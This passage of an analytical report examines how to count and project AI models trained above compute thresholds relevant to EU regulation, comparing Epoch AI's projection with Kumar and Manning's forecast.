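A cautious counter may include only models clearly above the threshold. With a at 0.7 and s at 1, a cutoff of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP cancels the inflation in the count, and a higher cutoff makes the count too low. On Epoch's list, the 1.4 × 10^25 cutoff would leave 19 of the 25 models that have a compute estimate. Requiring 90% confidence for each model would raise the cutoff to about 3.6 × 10^25 and leave only ten or so, far fewer than the 20 that are probably above the threshold.

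The search also misses some models, which lowers the count. Missing 22% of the models truly above the threshold would offset inflation of 28%. In mid-2025 the search at 10^25 probably missed a smaller share than that, because it covered all the companies known to have enough hardware. By late 2026, missing models were a much larger problem than estimation errors, because the list had not changed.

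A published count is therefore probably too high if it comes from a recent, thorough list based largely on benchmark scores, and probably too low if it comes from an old list or one limited to models with published compute.

### Why missing models matter more at 10^23 FLOP

Estimation errors matter less at 10^23 FLOP because more of the models have published parameters and training data, and because the number of models falls less steeply around that level. With a at 0.45, even an s of 1 inflates the count by only 11%. For the 324 models that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025, that would be about 32 too many. Counting only the notable models with a compute estimate would leave out 240 of the 324, and the true number missing is larger because 324 was a minimum.

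Individual models can still be hard to classify as above or below the threshold. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines estimates the compute of eight small models, which the Commission used to choose the threshold. By these estimates, seven are at or above 10^23 FLOP. Halving all the estimates would leave only two at or above the threshold, and doubling them would put all eight above it.

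One of the seven is an image model with a billion parameters, which its developer trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would be under the 10^23 threshold if utilisation were below about 46%. Typical utilisation is 30% to 50%, so the model is more likely below the threshold than above it.

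When counting models above 10^23 FLOP, most of the effort should go to searching, because a rough estimate for a newly found model improves the total more than a better estimate for a known one. At 10^25, if the list of models is recent, it is more useful to refine the estimates for models between about 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

### Whether developers stay just under a threshold

Developers may also reduce their training compute to stay below the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the EU's duties for systemic-risk models by using about 9% less training data, while one planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut compute by 80%. The incentive to stay below the threshold is therefore strongest for companies well behind the frontier.

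Erben and colleagues warn that any legal definition of training compute encourages designs that meet the definition but defeat its purpose. One such design builds a model from several smaller ones. Their proposed rule would count only the largest of these, so a model built from two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 6 × 10^24. They saw no evidence that developers would widely use this to avoid a threshold, and advised regulators to reconsider the rule if developers did. The Commission's guidelines prevent this by adding up the compute of all the models whose weights a developer combines, which gives 1.2 × 10^25.

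Several known models were trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Movie Gen and 01.AI's Yi Lightning. This is weak evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold. Meta's figures imply that Llama 3 8B and 70B were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model's compute follows from its size. Meta also released a model in the same family, Llama 3.1 405B, that used almost four times the threshold.

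Some crowding below the threshold is normal even when developers aren't avoiding it. With a at 0.7, there should be about 1.6 times as many models between half the threshold and the threshold as between the threshold and twice the threshold. Epoch's list has nine models from 10^25 up to 2 × 10^25, so about 15 between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 would not suggest avoidance. Avoidance would produce clearly more than 15, along with a gap just above the threshold.

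Outside estimates are too rough to show whether models cluster just below the threshold. If a group of developers all trained models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, errors with an s of 1 would put about 46% of the models above 10^25. This would hide the gap above the threshold and inflate the count more than usual. A reliable test would need disclosed figures for models released after the duties began to apply in August 2025. Nearly all the models on Epoch's list came out before then, and developers have not disclosed the compute for most leading models released since.

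Providers could also avoid the threshold when reporting compute, because they may choose how to calculate it. A provider that gets 9 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.26 × 10^25 by the other could report the lower figure if it honestly considered that figure accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both calculations, which would reveal such cases.

### How to report a count

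A useful count gives a range and explains how it was obtained. For Epoch's mid-2025 list, a full statement could read:

As of June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Of these, 25 had a numerical estimate. If all those estimates were halved, 24 of the 33 models would remain above the threshold. Another 22 models were probably below it, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Allowing for errors in both groups, the expected number above the threshold was roughly 27 to 33.

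The lower end of that range comes from correcting for Eddington bias, and the upper end from adding up each undecided model's chance of being above the threshold. The range covers only models that Epoch knew about, so readers also need to know how thorough the search was. A published total should name the undecided models, because developers may later disclose enough to show whether some of them belong in the count.

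A published count should give the date of the data, which can be much earlier than the date of publication. Because Epoch AI changes the file daily, anyone publishing a count should also save the copy they used. Without that copy, no one can tell whether a later increase came from new releases, late additions or revised estimates.

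## Projecting counts from the largest training run: Epoch AI's model

A count of released models goes out of date within months, so anyone planning further ahead needs a projection. Epoch AI published one on 30 May 2025, with an interactive tool for exploring the results. The method forecasts the compute of each year's largest training run, works out how the year's other models compare with it, and counts those above a threshold. The median result is 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. Grok-3, released in February 2025, had by that May been the only model with an estimate clearly above that level for some months.

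### The six inputs

Three inputs determine the size of the largest run: the cost of its hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. The other three concern the year's other models: the total number of notable models, the number that use more than 10% of the largest run's compute (called "near the top" below), and the historical distribution of compute across models.

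| Input | Starting value | Median path |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest run | About $3 billion at the start of 2025 | $200 billion in 2030, then 20% growth a year |
| Computing speed per dollar | H100 chips at $24,000 to $48,000 each, from July 2023 | 1.3 times higher each year |
| Length of the largest run | 100 days | 1.13 times longer each year |
| Notable models a year | 61 in 2025 | 18% growth a year |
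| Models near the top | About 7 in 2025 | 11% growth a year, reaching 11 in 2030 |
| Distribution of compute | Notable models from 2010 to 2024 | Same shape, adjusted near the top |

Working back from the 11 models in 2030 at 11% growth a year gives the starting value of 7. The other values are Epoch's.

### The largest run of 2025

The hardware cost is the purchase price of the whole computing cluster, including servers, switches and cables. At $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, $3 billion buys between 62,500 and 125,000 chips, or about 88,000 at a middle price of $34,000.

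The H100's peak speed is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes that training achieves 20% to 60% of the peak. Its central value is equivalent to about 50% at 16-bit or 25% at 8-bit, and both come to roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so:

88,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 17% below Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3. Setting every input to its low end gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and setting them all to their high ends gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

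The agreement with Grok-3 tests Epoch's arithmetic more than its forecast, because Epoch based its inputs partly on Grok-3 itself. It chose $3 billion to match the cost of the leading clusters at the time, including the $4 billion cluster that trained Grok-3, and took the 100 days from runs such as Grok-3 and GPT-4.

The projection also depends on the date assigned to the H100. The chip became available in September 2022, but Epoch dates it to July 2023 because developers have taken ten months on average to publish models trained on a new chip. Speed per dollar improves from that date and would be about 1.5 times the H100's by the start of 2025, which raises the largest run to about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

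### How fast the largest run grows

Epoch AI expects the speed of leading chips to grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year and their price by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2, so speed per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3. In its low projection, the length of the training run stays at 100 days because competition pushes developers to release new models often. In its high projection, the length grows by 31% a year and levels off after 2030 at about nine months. The median projection grows by about 13% a year.

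If investment triples each year, the largest run grows by:

3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4 times a year

Training compute has historically grown by a factor of 4.6 a year. These figures are close because Epoch calculated the investment trend by dividing the compute trend by the other two growth rates, rather than by fitting a trend to cluster costs directly.

The median scenario's $200 billion for 2030 is less than this growth rate implies. Starting from $3 billion in 2025, tripling every year gives $243 billion by 2029 and $729 billion by 2030, which is closer to the $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario. To reach $200 billion, investment has to grow by an average of only 2.3 times a year, and the largest run then grows by about 3.4 times a year. Epoch describes the median scenario as a simple extrapolation of past trends, but it is below the historical trend. Epoch had also cut the 2030 investment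 from about $300 billion after checking how much electricity the projection would need.

Later evidence suggests that the slower rate is reasonable. Epoch AI found that the training time of 38 frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, much faster than the 1.13 in the projection. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 and 1.4 implies that the cost of the cluster grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, though this is only a rough check because the periods differ. In a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI also found that the hardware cost of the leading ones had doubled each year, and it projected that the largest in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

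Training time cannot keep growing at 1.4 times a year for long. A developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms, so a run longer than a certain limit would have gone better if it had started later. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need more chips to maintain the same growth in compute.

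A more serious difficulty is that a company can buy a bigger cluster without doing a bigger training run. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. By then the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle had the computing power of 700,000 H100s and had cost $35 billion, including buildings and power. At the speed assumed above, it could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, six times as much as Grok 4 took. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them. But they also use their clusters for other work, and Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch as saying that big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best way to train.

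### Spreading compute over the year's other models

Most models use far less compute than the largest run. To find out how much less, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time for notable models from 2010 to 2024. It measured how far each model was above or below the line, then shifted and scaled these distances so that the largest run equals 1 and every other model is a fraction of it. This removes the growth in compute over time, so models from 2012 and 2023 can go in the same histogram.

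Epoch uses all 15 years because it found no clear trend in the shape of the distribution. But individual years differ enough that replacing the 2010 distribution with the 2017 one can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

The next step is to adjust the histogram to put the chosen number of models near the top, while keeping the largest run and the total the same. In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of 162 models, or about 7%, are near the top. A simple way to do this is to give the top band 7% of the probability and scale the lower bands so that they add up to 93%.

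Epoch then draws a fraction at random from the adjusted distribution for each of the year's models, multiplies each fraction by the compute of the largest run, and counts the results above each threshold. It adds up the yearly counts to get the cumulative count.

A made-up year shows how the counting works. Suppose the largest run takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP and developers release 80 notable models, seven of them near the top:

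| Share of the largest run's compute | Training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | 7 |
| 1% to 10% | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | 16 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Under 0.1% | Below 2 × 10^24 | 37 |

All seven models in the top band exceed 10^26 FLOP. The next band contains 16 models and covers one order of magnitude. Its upper end is twice 10^26, which puts 10^26 about 30% of the way down the band on a logarithmic scale. If the models are evenly spread on that scale, about five of the 16 exceed 10^26, for a total of 12. The same calculation gives 29 models above 10^25 FLOP.

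If the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 and the same 80 models are spread in the same way, the second band runs from 9.2 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and nearly all of it is above 10^26. The count rises from 12 to 22. In later years the threshold falls into bands where most models already exceed it, so growth in the largest run adds fewer and fewer models to the count. Eventually the annual count can grow only as fast as the total number of models.

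### Three scenarios

Epoch AI varies three inputs between its scenarios: investment, the total number of models, and the number of models near the top. Its counts are as of the start of each year.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Average yearly growth in that cost from $3 billion in 2025 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
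| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the top in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The growth rates in the second row are calculated from the investment figures. If the 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP run worked out above grows at those rates, the largest run passes 10^28 FLOP in late 2028, September 2027 and February 2027, respectively. These dates are within a few months of Epoch's years, so the simple reconstruction matches the full projection fairly well.

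In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress then holds back investment. These clusters include one with 400,000 chips, which Epoch priced at about $17 billion. Only one or two companies keep up, which leaves three models near the top, the historical median. Low investment and a high concentration of compute need not occur together, but Epoch combined them to get the lowest plausible count.

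In the aggressive scenario, investors who expect AI to automate much of the economy pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. Models near the top stay at 18% of the total. Epoch chose that percentage mainly to match a July 2024 staff forecast, whose average 90th percentile was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The figure of 528 therefore depends a good deal on judgment.

Staff forecasts also helped to set the other paths. On 24 March 2025, 13 people at Epoch gave a median and an 80% range for investment in the largest run in 2028 and for the number of models near the top in 2027. The chosen paths pass roughly through the averages of these forecasts, but this is weak support because the forecasters worked at the organisation making the projection and knew the same trends.

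The 80% intervals around each scenario reflect uncertainty in only the three inputs that do not vary between scenarios. Because they leave out uncertainty about investment and the number of models, and Epoch gives no probabilities for the scenarios, the range from 61 to 528 is not a confidence interval.

### The uncertain number of notable models

The annual number of notable models with a known compute figure has fallen slightly since 2021, and the scenarios differ in how they treat this fall. For the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI attributes all of it to reporting lag and extends the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021. The median scenario uses 18%, the growth rate when the weaker recent years are included. The conservative scenario adds only three or four models each year.

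It is unclear from the data whether growth is exponential or linear. Epoch compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity (lower scores are better). Linear growth scored better on data from 2010 to 2024 (59 against 71), but exponential growth scored better when the data started in 2000 (112 against 124). Epoch chose exponential growth for its median partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially.

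The median path also runs into a problem by 2030. Epoch extrapolates two series, one for all notable models with their own training run, which grows by 12% a year, and one for those with a known compute figure, which grows by 18%:

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 88 | 155 |
| Those with a known compute figure | 61 | 140 |
| Share with a known figure | 69% | 90% |

A rise from 69% to 90% would require much better disclosure, but leading developers have been publishing less. The median scenario's 162 models in 2030 are meant to continue the series with known figures, yet they exceed even the 155 for all notable models. The difference between 140 and 162 is about one year's growth, so one count may be for the start of 2030 and the other for the end.

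It is safer to treat the 162 as a rough figure for all notable models in 2030, which puts it only slightly above the trend. The projection is more likely to be too low in the first years, because it starts from 61 models, while the trend for all notable models gives 88. Many of the models without a compute figure come from leading developers, whose models are more likely than most to exceed a high threshold.

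### The median path and the threshold of 10^25 FLOP

In the median scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP reaches 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81 only at the end of 2028. In Epoch's projection, the yearly increase gets larger, but the growth rate falls from a factor of three during 2026 to about 1.7 a year after 2027. The count of models above 10^27 FLOP starts rising about a year later and passes 100 by 2030.

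If developers released 61 notable models in 2025 and the annual number grew 18% a year, they would release about 440 from 2025 through 2029. The 235 models projected to exceed 10^26 FLOP would be just over half of these. In early 2025, only the largest training run had reached that level.

Epoch AI's written results concentrate on 10^26 FLOP and above, but the same inputs give a minimum and maximum for the count above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 235 models above 10^26 FLOP also exceed 10^25, and 24 models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2024, so the minimum for the start of 2030 is about 260. If all 440 new models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the total would be about 460. The median must be between these two figures. It is probably in the upper half of the range because 10^25 FLOP would by then be about four orders of magnitude below the largest run. The higher path to 162 models in 2030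 would raise the maximum to about 530.

All these figures cover only notable models. Epoch warns that such counts miss models at thresholds far below the frontier. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be such a threshold, and applying Epoch's factor of four would raise the projected count from 235 to 940.

That factor is probably too high for 10^26 FLOP, because it comes from models above 10^23, many of which are too cheap to pass Epoch's cost test. At $2 an hour per H100 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Five years of improvement at 1.3 times a year would reduce that to about $38 million, still far above the test's $1 million threshold, so any such model that Epoch heard about would count as notable. If hundreds of companies could afford a run of that size in 2030, the number of notable models would grow faster than the 18% trend, which would make the projection too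 low.

### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI tested the projection by moving one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. For the distribution of compute, it compared the shapes from 2010 and 2017.

In the first years, the number of models near the top has the largest effect on the count, but by 2030 it hardly matters. In the made-up year, the largest run takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so moving a model from the second band to the top band can take it across the 10^26 threshold. Once the largest run is above 10^28 FLOP, both bands are entirely over the threshold, and moving a model between them doesn't change the count.

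The total number of models becomes more important over the same period. When most notable models exceed a threshold, doubling their number roughly doubles the count. The aggressive scenario has 1.9 times as many models in 2030 as the median, and its count above 10^26 FLOP is 2.2 times as high. The distribution of compute matters throughout the period because it determines how many models are just below the largest and how many are far below.

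Investment has a smaller but significant effect. Epoch puts its spread in 2030 at a factor of about 300, although Epoch's own scenarios, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, differ by a factor of 33. Either way, investment is more uncertain than chip performance and the length of the run, which matter least because their plausible values differ by a factor of only three to ten.

The ranking applies to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and would change at other thresholds. At 10^28 FLOP, which no model reaches until 2027 at the earliest, investment and the number of models near the top would still matter a lot in 2030. At 10^25 FLOP, the total number of models becomes the most important factor sooner. Better data on how many models developers release would therefore improve a projection of the EU count for 2030 more than a better forecast of the largest cluster would.

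### Checking the projection against the supply of electricity

The scenarios specify the cost of the largest cluster, but the other models need hardware too. In the median scenario, all the year's notable models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. Epoch AI estimated the total power and cost by adding up the projected FLOP for each year, calculating how many of the best chips would be needed if they ran all year, and multiplying by the power and cost per chip.

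An early version of the projection required too much power in 2030, so Epoch reduced its estimates of investment in that year's largest training run. It halved the aggressive scenario's figure from about $2 trillion and cut the median scenario's by about a third, to $200 billion.

With the lower figures, the median scenario needs about 1 GW for training in 2026 and 50 GW in 2030. AI data centres worldwide had about 11 GW in 2024, and Epoch expected around 100 GW by 2030. Training these models in 2030 would be possible but demanding, since it would take about half of the world's AI power capacity, not counting the power needed for experiments and serving users.

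The aggressive scenario would require about 700 GW of power in 2030, seven times the expected total, and up to $13 trillion of hardware. Epoch calls it plausible but unlikely. Epoch's support for the power figure is weak, because it describes the forecasts in a report by the research institute RAND as reaching 327 GW in one place and around 700 GW in another.

This is a much stronger reason to doubt the trillion-dollar cluster than the 528 models. The largest runs use nearly all the power, while a model just above 10^26 FLOP needs very little by comparison. At $38 million each, 500 such runs would cost about $19 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the median scenario's largest cluster. Several hundred such models therefore would not require extreme investment, as long as enough companies want to train their own.

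### What the projection leaves out

Epoch AI treats its inputs as independent, although they can affect each other. Heavy investment could speed up chip development, and faster improvement in chips would make long training runs less attractive. Epoch AI also leaves out algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. This progress could raise the count by encouraging companies to invest more, or lower it by letting them stop at smaller runs.

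The projection also assumes that regulation does not change what developers do, but the incentive that Erben and colleagues warn of could lead some developers to keep models just below a threshold. In the second year of the made-up example, about three of the 22 models above 10^26 FLOP are within a factor of 1.5 of that threshold. If their developers kept those models below it, the count would fall to about 19.

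The effect would be larger if the rules led companies to build on an existing model instead of training their own. Epoch counts only new training runs, so each time a company did this, the total would lose a model, however far above the threshold that model would have been. The EU's one-third rule for modified models gives companies some incentive to do this, because few modifications are large enough to meet it.

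## Projecting counts from total compute: Kumar and Manning's model

Kumar and Manning published their forecast on 21 April 2025, less than six weeks before Epoch AI's. They start from all the compute that goes into AI rather than from each year's largest training run. They then take the part of that compute that trains released models and divide it among models of different sizes. Their calculation therefore produces the number of models, which Epoch AI's takes as an input. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

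The calculation for each year has six steps:

1. Multiply the previous year's total AI compute by about 4.1.
2. Take the share that trains released models, which is 40% at first and 30% later.
3. Draw the largest-model share, the fraction of this training compute that goes into the year's largest model.
4. Divide the training compute among size bands, each one order of magnitude wide, counting down from the largest model.
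5. Draw models from each band until they have used up its compute.
6. Count the models above the threshold and add them to the total from earlier years.

Repeating this with different random draws gives a median and a 90% interval for each year.

### How fast total compute grows

The factor of 4.1 combines two growth rates. In the historical data, training compute grew by a factor of 6.3 a year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects a factor of 3.4 a year through 2027. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective:

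0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1

Over four years, compute multiplies by about 130 if it grows 3.4 times a year, about 280 at 4.1 times a year, and about 1,600 at 6.3 times a year.

The historical rate is faster than the growth of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI put at a factor of 4.6 a year. Total compute can outgrow the largest run only if that run's share of the total keeps shrinking. This can't continue for long, so giving the historical rate a low weight is reasonable.

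Dean's growth factor of 3.4 a year is for the leading AI company's compute, not the world's. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, as chips become 1.35 times as efficient and production becomes 1.65 times as large. He expects the leading company's share of that stock to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, which brings the company's growth to 3.4. Using 2.25 instead of 3.4 in the weighted average would lower the result from 4.1 to 3.3.

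However, 3.4 is probably the better figure for notable models. In Dean's forecast, OpenAI, xAI, and the general-AI projects of Google, Meta and China together use about 19% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and 66% three years later, so their combined share grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The other American companies' share falls from 23% to 11%, so their compute grows by a factor of only about 1.8 a year. Applying one rate to every developer probably overstates the growth of the smaller ones.

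### How much of it trains released models

Kumar and Manning also take the training share from Dean, with small adjustments. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs, 20% for generating synthetic data, 33% for serving customers, and the rest for research and monitoring. He keeps the training share at 40% through 2026 and lowers it to 20% by the end of 2027, as more compute goes to automated research. He calls this part of his forecast a best guess.

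Other estimates of training's share of AI compute differ widely. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, training takes 90% of AI compute in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026. Kumar and Manning suggest that this share may include experiments. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

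Under the EU's rules for cumulative compute, some of the 20% that Dean puts under synthetic data would also count as training.

The large range is less of a problem than it looks because total compute and the training share affect the count only through their product, and the number of models already released in 2024 limits how large that product can be. An error in the share by the same factor every year matters less than an unexpected change after 2024, even if the 2024 share is right.

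### Dividing the compute by model size

Kumar and Manning express each model's size as a fraction m of the year's largest model. A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that goes into models of size m or smaller. They plotted A(m) against m for notable models released from 2017 to 2023, with both axes logarithmic, and found roughly a straight line for each year:

log A(m) = k × log m + b

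The slope k measures how strongly compute is concentrated in large models. All models together use all the compute, so A(1) = 1 and b must be zero. This leaves:

A(m) = m^k

With k = 1, models up to a tenth of the largest one's size use 10% of the compute, which leaves 90% for the top band. Each band gets 10^k times as much compute as the one below it, or ten times as much when k = 1. Kumar and Manning sample k uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1, a range based on the historical slopes, so the top band gets between 87% and 92% of the compute.

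Kumar and Manning's data start in 2017, seven years later than Epoch AI's, because the transformer, the design behind most frontier models, came out that year. They left out DeepMind's AlphaGo systems as outliers.

### Why the largest-model share matters most

GPT-3 used about 46% of all the training compute in the 2020 data, while the largest model of 2022 used 15%. Kumar and Manning therefore let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50% from 2025 on. For 2024, they chose the share that gives the largest model the same training compute as GPT-4o.

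The effect of this share follows from a short calculation. Let C be the year's training compute and L the largest-model share, so that the largest model takes L × C. With k = 1, the top band gets 0.9 × C. It runs from a tenth of the largest model's size up to the full size, and the geometric mean of these limits is about 0.316 × L × C. The number of models of that size that fit into the band is:

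(0.9 × C) ÷ (0.316 × L × C) ≈ 2.85 ÷ L

The next band has a tenth of the compute, and each of its models uses a tenth as much, so it has the same number of models. Every band has about 57 models if the share is 5% and about 6 if it is 50%.

Kumar and Manning illustrate this with a year in which developers spend 10^30 FLOP on training. The table gives corrected values for their example:

| | L = 0.05 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 |
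|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (FLOP) | 5 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Average model in the top band (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^28 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| Compute in the top band (FLOP) | 9 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^29 |
| Models per band | 57 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Models in the top four bands | 228 | 114 | 23 |

Several numbers in the paper don't match the method. The average sizes in its tables for L = 0.05 and L = 0.5 are ten times too small, and the text gives 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP for L = 0.1, which is three times too large. The fourth band from the top should get 0.09% of the compute, not 0.009%. The counts of 56 and 5 models per band are nearly right, so the mistakes don't affect the argument.

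The geometric mean is only an approximation. With k = 1, models lie evenly along a logarithmic scale, which makes the average model in the top band about 0.39 times the size of the largest. The number per band is then 2.30 ÷ L, where 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10. The number of models above a threshold T in one year is:

N = ln(L × C ÷ T) ÷ L

This holds when the largest model is above the threshold. A higher L makes the largest model bigger, which puts more bands above the threshold, but it also leaves fewer models in each band. The next table shows the result for a year with 7 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute.

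| Largest-model share | Largest model (FLOP) | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 71 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 31 | 16 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 12 | 7 | 2.5 |

At 10^25 FLOP, the count varies by a factor of six across the range of shares, but by only about 15% when k changes from 1 to 0.9 or 1.1. Near the frontier, the effect of the share reverses, because no model reaches the threshold if the share is small.

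This also explains why the forecast's upper limits are so high. Lowering the share from 0.15 to 0.05 adds 40 models above 10^25 FLOP, while raising it to 0.5 removes only 19. Similarly, the 90% interval for the end of 2028 extends 141 models above the median but only 62 below it.

The projected counts also depend on how the share is drawn. Kumar and Manning use a log-normal distribution, which makes low shares more likely than high ones. When they instead drew all shares from 5% to 50% with equal probability, the median count for 2028 fell from 165 to 137 at the 10^25 FLOP threshold and from 81 to 68 at 10^26. One appendix describes equal-probability draws as the main method, but the headline results come from the log-normal version.

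The formula A(m) = m^k overstates the number of models most when the largest one uses a high share of total compute. With k = 1, it implies that models smaller than nine-tenths of the largest use 90% of the compute, but if the largest alone uses half, the others can use at most half. Setting the largest model's compute aside first lowers the count in the top band from 5.7 models to about 3.5 when that model's share is 50%, but only from 57 to 55 when it is 5%.

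In Epoch AI's median projection, all the year's notable models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so the largest model accounts for about 20% of the total.

### The forecast for each year

The main forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028. A second run in the table, which gives the historical growth rate a weight of one-third instead of one-quarter, produces slightly higher results. Its intervals give a good idea of the uncertainty in each year.

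| End of year | Above 10^25, main forecast | Above 10^25, one-third weight (90% interval) | Above 10^26, one-third weight (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 24 (19–29) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 48 (33–69) | 8 (5–11) |
| 2026 | 77 | 84 (54–128) | 26 (16–38) |
| 2027 | 117 | 129 (78–207) | 53 (30–87) |
| 2028 | 165 | 178 (106–305) | 87 (50–152) |

The main forecast's 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP.

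In a later workshop version, Kumar and Manning describe this growth as faster than linear but slower than exponential. They project that developers will add 22 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. Linear growth would add the same number each year. Exponential growth would multiply the total by a constant factor each year, but the projected factor falls from 2.0 in 2025 to 1.4 in 2028.

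The number of models above the threshold each year grows linearly because it depends on the logarithm of compute. If the largest model's share of total compute stays at 15%, each order of magnitude contains about 15 models. When total compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the largest run moves up by about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the annual count rises by about nine. The cumulative count therefore grows roughly with the square of time.

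A simple reconstruction closely reproduces the medians. It uses the formula for N with a share of 15%, starts with a largest run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and multiplies that run by 4.1 each year, except in 2027, when an assumed drop in the training share from 40% to 30% reduces the multiplier by a quarter.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25, reconstructed | New models above 10^25, main forecast | New models above 10^26, reconstructed |
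|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 31 | 32 | 16 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 39 | 40 | 23 |
| 2028 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 48 | 48 | 33 |

The share and the starting size were chosen to fit the 10^25 results, so agreement with those results is weak evidence. A better check is at 10^26, where the reconstruction gives a total of 78 models by the end of 2028, compared with 81 in the main forecast. Readers can therefore try other assumptions in a spreadsheet without rebuilding the simulation, although this gives only medians.

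### What happens under other assumptions

Kumar and Manning repeated the forecast with different inputs. The results for the end of 2028 have 90% intervals in brackets.

| Run | Above 10^25, end of 2024 | Above 10^25, end of 2028 | Above 10^26, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 23 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Historical growth weighted 10% | 20 | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
| Historical growth weighted 50% | 26 | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
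| All largest-model shares equally likely | 23 | 137 (88–287) | 68 (39–142) |
| GATE's larger training share | 46 | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |
| k from 0.5 to 0.7 | 19 | 359 (205–637) | 113 (63–196) |

The growth rate has a modest effect. Raising the weight of the historical rate from 10% to 50% increases growth from 3.7 to about 4.9 times a year, which triples the total compute by 2028. The median count above 10^25 FLOP rises by only 30%. (The caption of the 10% run has the two weights the wrong way round, as its lower counts show.)

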